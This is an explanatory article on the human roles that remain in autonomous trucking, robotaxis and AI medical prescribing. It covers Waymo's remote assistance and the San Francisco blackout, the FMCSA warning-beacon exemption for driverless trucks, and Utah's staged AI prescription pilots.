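All seven companies said their vehicles would not follow dangerous advice, but an incident in Austin, Texas, in January 2026 casts doubt on that. According to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus and sent a query to an agent in Michigan about whether the bus had active signals. The agent wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were extended. Nobody was hurt. A car can reject a suggested path if it detects a cyclist there, but this query was about something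 the car could not detect with confidence, so it had little basis for rejecting the answer. Human drivers also wrongly passed the bus, and six vehicles did so in all.

Remote staff can also help after a crash. When a Waymo car struck a student in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries, a remote agent called 911 and later directed the car to the curb, the NTSB reported in a separate investigation.

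### When every truck asks at once

If a truck can stop safely while it waits for remote help, a slow response mainly delays the trip. The number of staff required then depends on how often trucks need help and whether several need it at once.

Suppose that 100 trucks each make one three-minute request every five hours. Together they would make 20 requests an hour, which on average is 60 minutes of work, or enough to occupy one person full time. One person would not be enough, because they would have no spare time to catch up after two requests arrived together. Three people would seem to be enough. If requests arrive at random and independently of each other, the standard queueing formula implies that about 1 in 11 would have to wait, and the average wait across all requests would be about eight seconds.

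If a sudden ice storm made all 100 trucks request help at once, the requests would take 300 minutes of work, or 100 minutes for three people. The average truck would wait about 48 minutes before anyone looked at its request. To clear the queue in ten minutes, the company would need 30 people, each of whom would be busy about 3% of the time on an ordinary day. Some have proposed legal limits on the number of vehicles per remote worker, which would shorten the queue but wouldn't stop the requests from arriving at the same time.

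Doctors who handle cases that software escalates could face a similar surge if, say, a drug recall affected thousands of patients, though they could leave the mild cases until the next day.

### The San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many of Waymo's cars stopped at darkened traffic lights or in traffic lanes. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo's first explanation, said that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller.

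The explanation was plausible but didn't cover the scale of the problem. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that in early January, a Waymo representative refused to give California's Public Utilities Commission the number of stalled cars, citing trade secrets. Three weeks later, the company released some figures in a filing to the commission. Waymo (2026) said that 829 of its cars had operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and had made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In over 96% of cases, the car eventually drove on by itself; in the rest, workers had to retrieve it.

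The city's account mostly fits these figures. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA, 2026) reported at least 63 manual retrievals, just under 4% of the 1,593 stops. It also reported that more than 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but it seems to have mistaken the number of stops for the number of cars. The stop count is also an imperfect measure of stalls, because it includes ordinary traffic jams, as Waymo pointed out, and leaves out stops shorter than two minutes.

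The accounts differ more on the consequences. Waymo said it knew of two cases in which emergency workers had moved its cars. The Transportation Authority said at least three cars had hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that caused the blackout. Waymo also said it had paused its service as officials were urging people to stay off the streets. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that Mayor Daniel Lurie had phoned Waymo's chief executive to demand that the cars leave the road, which the company did not mention. At a hearing in March, Waymo still would not say how long its cars had blocked traffic.

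Like the ice storm in the example, the blackout made many vehicles request help at once. A single burst of requests would probably not have overwhelmed Waymo. If each request took 30 seconds and 70 agents were on duty, as in February, they could have answered one from every car in about six minutes. But the volume rose sharply at about 5 p.m., and Waymo suspended the service almost an hour later. The most likely reason is that requests kept coming, because a car that got past one dark signal soon met another. Stanford CIS, a center for internet law, also noted that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. Staff might therefore have had to free particular cars first, which a system that handles each request separately may not do.

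Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. That seems right for the staffing and the slow response, but the rule that generated the requests was part of the software. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, and it can now mark an area as blacked out so that cars there ask less often.

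It is also risky for cars to ask remote staff for confirmation less often, because those checks were there to catch mistakes. Police may direct traffic by hand in a blackout. Waymo recalled its cars in November 2026 partly because they struggled at intersections controlled this way, Mack Hogan reported in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. A car that treats such an intersection as a four-way stop without asking staff could drive out when an officer is holding traffic back.

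The new alert also covers only one cause of mass stalls. Over the Fourth of July in 2026, Waymo cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco, according to *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026). In November, a storm left several cars stuck on flooded streets, and the company paused its service in the city again, as *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reported.

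Aurora told Markey that if nobody answers a truck's request, the truck will do something safe, such as pulling off the freeway. If the trucks can always do this, a long queue of requests will delay freight and leave a line of trucks on the shoulder. Waymo's cars could also pull over without help, but many waited at the intersection for an answer. Regulators should therefore ask Aurora where its trucks wait, and test what happens when dozens of them request help at once and nobody responds.

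## Work on the road and in the clinic that still needs a person

Observers and remote staff back up a machine that does the main work, while other people do work the machine doesn't do at all. For this second kind of work, a person is practically necessary if no machine can yet do it well enough, and legally necessary if the law requires a person, whatever machines can do.

Legislators tend to require people for work that only people can do, but legal requirements don't always match the need for a person. Until October 2025, federal rules required somebody to walk along the highway and set out reflective triangles behind a stopped truck, although flashing lights on the cab might have warned other drivers about as well. No law requires a doctor to be present when someone asks a chatbot about a sudden headache, even though people who rely on chatbots this way often reach the wrong conclusion.

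### The warning triangle

When a truck stops on a highway or its shoulder for any reason other than ordinary traffic, the driver must turn on the hazard flashers and, within ten minutes, put out warning devices, usually three reflective triangles. On a divided highway, these go about 10, 100 and 200 feet behind the truck. If the truck is within 500 feet of a curve or the crest of a hill, the driver must place a triangle far enough back, up to 500 feet, that approaching traffic will see it before the truck.

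A truck with nobody in it can't do this, so Reason's *The Trump Administration Waives Obscure Safety Rule Blocking Driverless Trucks* (2025) called the rule a "de facto ban" on autonomous trucking. That is a slight exaggeration. Aurora's *Standing Up for Safety* said the company could still comply when it launched its driverless trucks. After the launch, Aurora told the truckers' magazine Land Line that it had thoroughly tested its process for placing triangles, but the magazine complained that nobody had explained the process.

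Strictly, the rule required only that someone be able to reach the truck within ten minutes, so that person didn't have to be aboard. At 65 miles an hour, a roadside crew covers less than 11 miles in that time, so Aurora would have needed about a dozen crews on standby between Dallas and Houston, even if they could set off instantly and never had to turn around to reach the right side of the highway.

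### Why regulators refused in 2024

In 2023 Aurora and Waymo, which was then also developing trucks, asked the FMCSA to let Level 4 trucks use cab-mounted amber beacons. By law, the agency may grant an exemption only if it would likely achieve a level of safety "equivalent to, or greater than" the level without the exemption, and the applicant has to supply the evidence.

The companies submitted two studies. Waymo sponsored a test by the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute, in which 48 people drove past a stopped truck on a closed track. Aurora parked a truck beside Interstate 45 and used its sensors to record how more than 7,000 passing vehicles reacted. Overall, slightly more drivers responded to the beacons than to the triangles.

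FMCSA turned the companies down in December 2024, and its *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2024) gives the reasons. In five of the eight combinations of road shape and time of day that Aurora tested, a smaller share of drivers responded to the beacons than to the triangles. On the track in daylight, all 12 drivers who met the truck after a curve noticed it when it had triangles, but only 9 of 12 did when it had beacons.

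The result on the curve could easily be chance. If the two devices were equally good and 3 of the 24 drivers missed the truck, all three would be in the beacon group about one time in nine. But such a small test also can't show that beacons are as good as triangles, which the companies had to show.

More seriously, neither study included a stopped truck with no warning device. Drivers may have been reacting only to a large truck on the shoulder. If so, beacons and triangles would get similar scores even if both were useless.

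The FMCSA also objected to the breadth of the request. The companies wanted an exemption for the whole industry, covering "any configuration of similar effectiveness", based on studies on a Virginia test track and a few miles of Texas interstate. Aurora had tested the beacons for only about 64 minutes in total. In both studies, a person seems to have turned on the lights, so neither showed that an ADS would turn them on. The agency did not rule out a narrower application.

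### What changed by October 2026

Aurora and Waymo sued in January 2025. Marc Scribner, a transportation researcher at the Reason Foundation, complained that the FMCSA had demanded evidence for warning beacons when it had none for warning triangles. The agency had conceded much of this that same month, when it called whether warning devices improve safety at all a "historically unresolved" question. Nobody had measured how well triangles work, so there was no baseline for testing whether beacons were equivalent.

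The Trump administration at first defended the refusal in court. In October 2025, the Senate confirmed Derek Barrs as head of the FMCSA, and within about a week the agency granted Aurora a three-month waiver. Aurora moved to drop its lawsuit. The FMCSA kept reissuing the waiver, most recently in *Waiver of Warning Device Requirements* (2026), which ran until October 9. A five-year exemption took effect two days earlier. The table compares the terms of the first waiver, from FMCSA's *Waiver of Warning Device Requirements* (2025), with those of the exemption, from Cruz (2026), *U.S. Approves Beacons Instead of Triangles for Certain Level 4 Autonomous Trucks*.

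| | Request refused in 2024 | First waiver, October 2025 | Exemption, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may use beacons | Any company with Level 4 trucks | Aurora, and companies that notify the FMCSA and certify that they meet the terms | Aurora, and companies that notify the FMCSA and show that they meet the terms |
| Where | Nationwide | Mainly interstates | Each truck's validated operating domain |
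| Time allowed to turn them on | Companies promised immediate activation | 10 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Reports to the FMCSA | Too little monitoring, in the agency's view | Crashes within five days, and a report after each term | Certain crashes within five days, and a report every year |

Both the waiver and the exemption specify the beacons' color and brightness, require backup power, and exclude passengers and hazardous materials.

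FMCSA (2026) said in a letter to Aurora explaining the waiver's renewal that these limits fixed the defects in the original request. Some do, because the agency now knows who is using the beacons and what they look like, and it will hear about crashes. But the evidence on how drivers respond came from the same two studies.

The agency argued in part that the situations in which beacons had done worse would seldom arise, because interstates have few sharp curves and crests. Aurora's study weakens this argument because it took place on an interstate. On an ordinary trip to Houston, Aurora's trucks could meet the same curves and crest where slightly fewer drivers had responded.

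The FMCSA also changed how it treated the lack of evidence about triangles. In 2024 it counted this against the companies. In 2026 it reasoned that, since nobody knew how much safety triangles provide, it was enough for drivers to notice and respond to beacons at a similar rate to triangles. That seems reasonable for a small trial with close reporting, but less so for a five-year exemption during which Aurora expects its fleet to grow to thousands of trucks.

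The first waiver produced evidence that the beacons turn on reliably, but little about whether they keep other vehicles from hitting a stopped truck. According to FMCSA's *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2026), Aurora reported that 34 trucks had driven more than 500,000 miles under the waiver and had their beacons on for nearly ten hours, with no malfunctions and no collisions while stopped with the beacons on. By the rule of three, no collisions in ten hours is compatible with a rate as high as one every three or four hours spent on the shoulder.

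When the FMCSA granted the exemption, it also noted that beacons spare drivers from walking into traffic to place triangles. That is an odd reason to exempt trucks with no driver, and the agency had discounted it on those grounds in 2024. It would be a much better reason to let ordinary truckers use beacons, as Aurora has suggested, but the exemption does not cover them.

### The owner-operators' objection

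The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association (OOIDA) opposed the exemption throughout. Land Line's *OOIDA pokes holes in driverless truck exemption request* (2026) reported its position that regulators should wait until the technology "has been perfected". That standard is too strict, since warning triangles are themselves far from perfect. They can blow over, and a driver may take ten minutes to set them out, while a beacon can start flashing as soon as the truck stops.

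The association's specific objections are better. A triangle 500 feet behind the truck gives a driver going 65 miles an hour about five more seconds of warning. A light on the cab can't do this if a hill or bend hides the cab, and a tall trailer may also block the light. OOIDA also pointed out in 2023, according to Land Line, that triangles still work when a truck loses all its power. Backup power protects the beacons against a single failure, but perhaps not against a fire or a crash that cuts both supplies.

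Regulators could deal with much of this without putting anyone in the cab. They could require that a truck, if it can still move, stop where approaching drivers can see its cab from at least 500 feet away. When it can't do that, the company would have to send someone with warning triangles.

Small operators also complain of unfairness. In a public comment reprinted by CDLLife (2026), the owner of three dump trucks called the exemption a "regulatory double standard" because human drivers would still have to follow the old rule. Everyone should be allowed to use beacons if they are as safe, and nobody should if they aren't. The FMCSA is planning a study of whether warning devices improve safety, which would help settle the matter. OOIDA told the agency that it should not grant special exemptions to fast-track autonomous vehicles, according to Land Line's *Autonomous vehicles the driving force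 behind warning device study* (2026).

Supporters of the exemption sometimes argued for it solely on the grounds that the truck has no driver. The Fraternal Order of Police (2026), a police union, wrote that "clearly this rule cannot apply to autonomous commercial vehicles". But if a truck with nobody on board can't follow a safety rule, one could just as well conclude that it should carry a person. The better argument is that something else on the truck warns other traffic in place of the warning triangle.

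### The rest of the trucker's work

Most of a trucker's other duties have no equivalent of the beacon, and developers assign them to people who work at the ends of the route.

**Inspection.** Sensors can monitor tire pressure and brake temperature, but a person is still better at spotting a chafed air hose or a cracked wheel. The Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance, an association of inspectors and trucking companies, has designed a procedure for driverless trucks in which trained staff inspect each truck before it leaves. The truck then signals to roadside officers that it has passed, so they don't normally need to stop it.

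Staff at the terminal can do the fueling. A tractor that carries 200 gallons of diesel and gets 6.5 miles to the gallon can travel 1,300 miles, which is enough to get from Fort Worth to Phoenix.

**Securing loads.** Straps work loose as a truck vibrates, so federal rules require the driver to recheck the cargo within the first 50 miles and then at least every 150 miles or three hours, whichever comes first. On the 600-mile route from Fort Worth to El Paso, that would mean four stops. The rule doesn't apply to a sealed trailer that the driver has orders not to open. Driverless trucks are therefore much better suited to boxed goods in sealed trailers than to lumber on a flatbed, which needs a person both to tighten the straps and to meet the legal requirement.

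A broken-down truck is safer once it reaches a minimal risk condition, but someone still has to change the tire or tow the truck. In West Texas, that person may be more than an hour away, so a specialist may ride in the back of Aurora's trucks on longer routes.

**Police stops.** A driverless truck must recognize a police car behind it and pull over. The officer can then speak to remote staff by phone and get the documents electronically. But if the officer wants to look inside the trailer, somebody has to come and open it.

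**City streets.** A truck making a delivery may have to swing across two lanes to turn a corner, squeeze past a double-parked van and reverse into a narrow dock. Waymo's cars already drive in cities, so automating this is possible in principle. But each new address adds streets and a dock to the operating domain, perhaps for only a few miles of driving. Adding 200 miles of interstate may be easier and is worth far more.

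The hub model avoids the last of these problems. A local driver picks up a loaded trailer at a warehouse and takes it to a yard near the highway. Staff there inspect the trailer and couple it to a driverless tractor, which hauls it to another yard hundreds of miles away. A second local driver then takes the trailer to the customer.

If each tractor swap took half an hour, the two would add an hour to a trip from Dallas to Houston that otherwise takes less than four hours. The delay would matter much less on the 1,000-mile trip to Phoenix, because a person driving alone would have to stop for ten hours' rest on the way. The model therefore works best on long routes with plenty of freight at both ends.

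### Bills in Congress and the federal strategy

The BUILD America 250 Act, a large transportation bill in Congress, would set general rules on when an automated truck or bus needs a person. It would require someone aboard school buses, Level 3 trucks and vehicles carrying hazardous loads. Remote drivers would need a commercial license, and the bill would regulate their hours. Its rules would override conflicting state laws.

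The case for requiring a person aboard each of these vehicles depends on what that person has to do. A Level 3 truck needs one because someone may have to take over from the system. A school bus driver also keeps order, watches children cross the road and gets them out if there is a fire, and a bus that drove itself perfectly would still need someone to do these things. The case is less clear for hazardous loads. Someone who is only a passenger can't prevent a crash. If unhurt, they could keep bystanders away from a leaking tank afterwards, but remote staff could tell firefighters what was in it.

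The licensing rule could also end up covering only remote driving. It would then not affect Aurora's remote staff, who give advice but cannot drive its trucks.

Preemption matters because long-haul trucks cross state lines. Several states have considered bills to require a human operator in heavy trucks, and one such law in the middle of a route could stop driverless service along the whole route. California allowed no testing of heavy autonomous trucks until August 2026, when Aurora and Kodiak received the first permits. *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* (Popa, 2026) reported that the Teamsters union had sued days earlier to have the new rules repealed. The triangle waivers already overrode conflicting state rules for interstate freight, but only those on warning devices. The drawback of wider preemption is that a state with icy mountain passes would have less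 power to set stricter rules than those in Texas.

OOIDA strongly supports BUILD America 250, even though it opposed the triangle exemption. In a letter to the House committee behind the bill, OOIDA praised the money for truck parking, a guarantee that truckers can use restrooms where they pick up and deliver, and a ban on predatory leasing schemes. Its support is therefore not good evidence that truckers like the automation rules. OOIDA opposes the SELF DRIVE bill, which deals mainly with how manufacturers show that a vehicle is safe and less with who must be aboard.

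BUILD America 250 was still not law in early November 2026. If it isn't enacted before the new Congress convenes in January 2027, it will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

Federal agencies can do some of this without Congress. *What DOT's AV Strategy Means for Trucking* (Lockridge, 2026) reports that the Department of Transportation published a strategy in September 2026 that plans regulations for driverless trucks, freight corridors across state lines and federal safety standards. *USDOT maps the road ahead for autonomous trucks* (Garner-Bunch, 2026) describes the aim as a clearer path from limited to broader deployments. A strategy doesn't bind anyone until agencies turn it into rules, which can be slow. The FMCSA was already working on a rule for driverless trucks when it refused the triangle exemption in 2024.

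One NHTSA proposal, issued the following month, would drop requirements for unnecessary manual controls and allow special blue-green lights to show that a vehicle is driving itself, according to *Blue-green lights could signal driverless operation under NHTSA proposal* (Garner-Bunch, 2026). Requiring a steering wheel is pointless in a truck that nobody will ever drive, but in the hub model people may still want to move the tractor around the yard, and a mechanic may need to drive it off the shoulder after a breakdown. A company that removed the wheel would have to find other ways to do these things.

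### Examination, procedures and choices

In medicine, the law usually requires a person to make a decision, such as signing a prescription, but the practical need is often for someone to do physical work. To check for appendicitis, a doctor presses on the patient's abdomen and feels whether the muscles tighten. MIRA, the agent in the emergency-case study, could request examination findings only because staff at the Boston hospital had already examined the patients. A CT scan sometimes makes the physical examination less important, but it involves some radiation and a wait. Software that diagnoses abdominal pain therefore still needs a person to examine the patient, though a nurse could be trained to do this instead of a doctor.

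Medical procedures are harder to automate. Someone still has to take the biopsy, set the bone or put in the breathing tube. Robots are beginning to do parts of this work. In *SRT-H*, Ji Woong Kim and colleagues (2025) described a robot that clipped and cut the duct and artery of eight pig gallbladders without a surgeon controlling it. But the organs had already been removed from the animals, so they didn't bleed or move with breathing. A robot would have to cope with bleeding, movement and unexpected anatomy before it could replace a surgeon.

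Some medical decisions also have no single right answer for a machine to find. *Fifteen-Year Outcomes after Monitoring, Surgery, or Radiotherapy for Prostate Cancer*, by Freddie Hamdy and colleagues (2023), reports a trial that randomly assigned 1,643 men whose cancer had not spread beyond the prostate to monitoring, surgery or radiotherapy. After a median of 15 years, 2.7% had died of the cancer, with no significant difference between the three groups. But the cancer spread more often in the monitoring group, while surgery more often caused incontinence and sexual problems. The best option depends on how much a man minds each of these outcomes.

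The patient is the person needed here. A doctor can explain the options and notice when a patient is agreeing only to be polite, but software might learn to do this too. Some people would still want to talk to a human, and whether they have a moral claim to one is a separate question from how well the software does the job.

### Drawing out the history

A diagnosis depends on what the patient reports, and patients often leave out important details. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Andrew Bean, Rebecca Payne, Guy Parsons and colleagues, 2026) tested how well chatbots work under these conditions. The researchers gave 1,298 people in the UK written scenarios and asked them to imagine being ill, name conditions that might explain the symptoms, and choose what to do, from treating themselves at home to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned participants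 to use one of three language models or, in a control group, whatever they would normally use, such as a search engine.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |

People who used a chatbot did no better than the control group. The models contained the necessary knowledge, but people got little of its benefit through conversation.

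The right answer was lost at two points. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only about two-thirds of the conversations, often because people had left out details and the model had not asked for them. Then, in about half of the conversations where the right answer came up, the person left it out of their own answer. They had no good way to tell it apart from the model's other suggestions. Two people described the symptoms of a brain hemorrhage in very similar words, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

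A good doctor helps at both points, by asking whether the headache came on suddenly and making sure the patient leaves knowing what to do. This is the reverse of the triangle case, because the law let people manage without a doctor but they couldn't do it well.

The participants were not ill, and someone in pain might describe it better or worse than someone working from a script. The three models are also from 2024, so the percentages may be out of date. When the researchers replaced the human participants with simulated ones played by a language model, the results were considerably better. That finding may last longer than the percentages, and it means tests like MIRA's, which use simulated patients, may overstate how well software would do with real people.

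Software designed to take a history could remove much of the problem. In *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, Tao Tu and colleagues (2025) compared AMIE, Google's medical system, with primary care doctors. Trained actors played patients in 159 scenarios and consulted one or the other by text chat. AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate, and specialists rated its conversations higher on most measures. The doctors were at a disadvantage because they don't normally consult by text, and the actors were probably easier to interview than the general public. Still, AMIE led the conversation, while the chatbots in Bean's study mostly responded to whatever people typed. The need for a doctor to draw out the history may therefore come more from how companies designed those chatbots than from a lasting limit on machines. A company that wants to offer diagnosis without a doctor should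 have to show that its software can take a history from untrained patients who describe their own symptoms.

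## Handing prescriptions and diagnoses over in stages

A company can gather that evidence from real patients while doctors still check every decision, then reduce the checking as results come in. Hospitals train junior doctors similarly. Utah is trying this approach with prescriptions, and so far it has done more to expose weaknesses than to prove safety. Regulators instead allowed a few diagnostic devices to make decisions without a doctor on the basis of a formal trial held before the devices went on sale.

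### How the stages work

In a staged handover, doctors usually review every decision before it takes effect, then every decision afterwards, and finally only a sample. Throughout, the software works only within a narrow operating domain and escalates anything outside it. The table shows the stages of two Utah pilots. The Doctronic terms come from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), and the Nolla terms from ASCO AI in Oncology.

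| What doctors review | Doctronic (renewals), original terms | Nolla Derm (acne) |
|---|---|---|
| Every prescription, before it goes to the pharmacy | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Every prescription, afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 500 patients, reviewed daily |
| A sample, afterwards | 5–10% each month | A sample each week |

In the middle stage, a doctor who spots a mistake can still phone the patient, perhaps before the second dose. In the last stage, doctors don't look at most prescriptions unless someone complains.

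Random sampling usually catches a general decline in accuracy but often misses a rare fault. Suppose software issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and doctors check 100 of them at random. If an update raises the error rate to 5%, the sample will almost certainly contain some errors. But if 1 prescription in 200 is wrong, there is a 61% chance that the sample will contain none. Doctors could make better use of the same hours by checking a larger share of prescriptions for riskier drugs.

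A staged plan also needs a way to return to an earlier stage, because software that has passed a test can perform worse after an update or with different patients. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, a critical failure or severe adverse event in a pilot like Nolla's pauses autonomous prescribing and returns every case to human review.

### Doctronic's renewals

Doctronic's service opened in January 2026. The patient first proves their identity and uploads a photo of the pill bottle or its label. The software checks the photo against Surescripts, a national network of pharmacy records, and escalates the case if it finds a more recent prescription with a different dose. It then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and whether the drug is working. If everything fits the guidelines, it recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. It is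 not allowed to change a dose or start a new drug. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point, and pharmacists can send a renewal back to a doctor.

The agreement listed 192 drugs. Many are mild, such as vitamins and allergy tablets, but the list also includes antidepressants, birth control pills and blood thinners. It leaves out controlled substances such as opioids, which removes much of the risk that patients with an addiction could exploit the system. It also omits injections and short courses of antibiotics.

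The software's biggest limitation is that a pharmacy record shows which drugs a patient collected, but not their kidney function or what a specialist recently told them. In a May memo, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) considered requiring Doctronic to obtain each patient's medical record or offer them a free video appointment. It decided that the company should only encourage these steps, because a strict rule would shut out people with no regular doctor, who make up 22% of Utah adults by one estimate. It also pointed out that doctors often renew prescriptions with little information. For example, a doctor covering for a colleague may work through a queue of requests without looking closely at recent tests.

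That comparison with ordinary practice is fair. The memo's other main argument, that the list already excluded the drugs for which records matter most, is weaker. The list includes the diabetes drug metformin, even though the memo itself describes kidney tests as relevant to it. The memo also proposed that patients on certain blood thinners see a doctor after about 90 days and have current lab results on file. If a drug needs those checks, its safety depends on information the pharmacy record lacks.

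The office has since tightened the pilot. It removed flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, and butalbital, a sedative used for headaches, and changed the test for leaving the first phase. Originally, Doctronic needed only 250 cases in total, so it could have passed mostly on blood pressure tablets, before some drugs on the list had come up at all. Now it needs 250 prescriptions in each group of drugs, and the office must still approve the move. This is an improvement, because a good record with allergy tablets is hardly evidence of how well it would handle blood thinners.

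### What the first five months showed

In May 2026, the state published results from the pilot's first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reported that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a lab result, for the rest. They considered 31% of the escalations overcautious.

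Out of 100 requests, the software would have renewed 72 by itself, and the reviewing doctor would have held up six or seven of those. The doctor would also have renewed about nine of the 28 that the software escalated. The software was fairly cautious overall, but the requests it escalated were not always the ones that worried the doctors.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives a more favorable figure. In 97% of cases, at least one doctor found the renewal appropriate. But a second doctor reviewed only the renewals that the first had questioned, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. If second doctors had also reviewed the renewals the first had accepted, they would probably have questioned some of those.

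The office says that pilots like Nolla's must reach at least 95% agreement before doctors stop approving prescriptions in advance. If the same threshold applied to Doctronic, it would fail with the 91% figure and pass with the 97% figure.

Neither figure measures how often the software was right. The doctors judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, so if it failed to ask about dizziness, they might not have known about it either. They also worked for Doctronic, and like other reviewers they may have been inclined to accept the software's suggestions. Some of their objections may also have been mistaken. The state has started an independent review, which would help with the doctors' possible bias, but only following patients over time would show whether the renewals harmed them.

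The results do make it unlikely that the software approves nearly everything or ignores obvious warning signs. An earlier status report, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, gives some idea of how serious the disagreements were. After about three months, the office had heard of no serious safety incidents, and Doctronic had rated each disagreement it reported as no more than a "minor-to-moderate" risk. Outside testers who tried to trick the system found vulnerabilities, but the office thought ordinary users were unlikely to be harmed.

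The office had no robust evidence of benefits either. The memo cites an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take their medicines as prescribed, so the potential benefit is large. But nobody yet knows how many Doctronic patients would otherwise have gone without their medicines rather than phoned their doctor.

### The medical board's demand

On April 20, 2026, eleven members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked for the pilot to stop. They complained that the board had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. They also argued that renewing a prescription is a clinical decision, in which a doctor should consider whether the dose, the side effects and the drug itself are still acceptable. Without that review, a patient might stay on an outdated treatment for years.

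The next day, the state refused to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said that several medical professionals had vetted the pilot before launch, and that a suspension was unnecessary because a doctor was still approving every renewal.

That was a good reason not to stop the first phase, but it doesn't show whether the second will be safe, because doctors will then stop approving renewals in advance. The board's clinical argument also applies to doctors. If busy doctors already renew prescriptions with little review, as the office believes, patients already face the risk the board described. Software that asks every patient about side effects might reduce that risk.

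The board's complaint about consultation was stronger. The board was to receive Doctronic's benchmark results under the agreement, so it is odd that nobody asked for its opinion beforehand. Public Citizen backed the call for a suspension, and the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to push for strong safeguards. The board has since set up a working group that discusses proposed pilots with the state.

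Fierce Healthcare reported that Doctronic was still in its first phase seven months after launch, though ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) had said in July that the company expected to move to fully automated renewals soon. Doctronic's first 12-month term was due to end in October 2026, and the state had to decide whether to extend it.

### Nolla's acne prescriptions

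Nolla Derm goes further, because its software diagnoses a condition and starts a treatment. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* describes a $4.99 subscription with weekly check-ins. Patients who are not improving move on to a clinician. The app must block or escalate minors, severe cases, and anyone who is pregnant or breastfeeding.

If the reviewing doctors find no serious errors in the first 100 patients, the rule of three implies only that the true rate is probably below about 3%. At that rate, 10,000 patients would suffer 300 serious errors. The 3% bound assumes that the doctors notice every error. If they catch 70%, it rises to about 4.3%. If they find no serious errors in all 600 patients in the first two stages, the bound falls to 0.5%, or about 0.7% if they catch 70% of errors.

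These numbers are tolerable for acne creams. Most mistakes would mean sore skin or a few wasted weeks, and the weekly check-ins should catch many of them. The company also says it tested the system on more than 10,000 cases beforehand. For a blood thinner, a 3% rate of serious error would be far too high. The number of patients in each stage should depend on how bad a mistake could be. Doctronic's 250 prescriptions for each group of drugs looks small by that standard, because even if none of them involved a serious error, the true rate could still be 1.2%.

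The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Smarter Psychiatry. Faster Refills. Safer Care* describes another pilot, in which Legion Health renews drugs for conditions such as anxiety and depression. The pilot uses the same numbers as Doctronic's original agreement, 250 requests and then 1,000, which seem to have become a template even though the dangers are different. Suicidal thoughts, for example, are an emergency that a patient may well hide.

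### Is the software a device or a practitioner?

In the US, the federal government regulates medical devices and the states license people who practice medicine. Software that prescribes doesn't clearly belong to either category. Utah can waive its own rules but not federal ones, so Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, asked in ASCO AI in Oncology whether Nolla's system is a medical device and, if so, whether it needed Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clearance before the pilot began.

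Doctronic's executives regard their AI as part of the practice of medicine, which would leave its regulation to the states. In an Associated Press story, they would not say whether they had sought the FDA's permission. But the FDA is supposed to oversee AI that directly affects medical decisions, and some experts think that Doctronic's does. A 2016 federal law exempts some software that advises health professionals if they can independently review the basis for its advice. That exemption seems hard to apply once the software sends prescriptions to a pharmacy before any professional has seen them.

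According to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), the FDA has signaled that it doesn't plan to intervene. This lets the pilots continue but doesn't settle the law, and a later administration could take a different view. The classification also affects how much evidence exists before patients use the software. The maker of a new kind of diagnostic device generally has to show the FDA how accurate the device is, whereas a Utah pilot collects much of its evidence after launch.

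### Devices that already decide alone

The best-known autonomous device checks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. A staff member at an ordinary clinic photographs the patient's eyes. The software then refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises another test in a year, without a doctor reading the images first. The FDA authorized the device in 2018, under the name IDx-DR, after a trial that Michael Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) reported in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices*.

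The company Oxipit received European certification in 2022 for ChestLink, which reports chest X-rays by itself when it classifies them as normal with high confidence and leaves the rest to radiologists. *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (Louis Plesner and colleagues, 2023) tested it on past X-rays from Danish hospitals.

| | Retinal screening | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analyzed | 819 | 1,529 |
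| Patients with disease or an abnormal X-ray whom it flagged | 87.2% | 99.1% |
| Patients without one whom it cleared | 90.7% | 28.0% |
| Cases it could settle without a doctor | About 96% | 7.8% |

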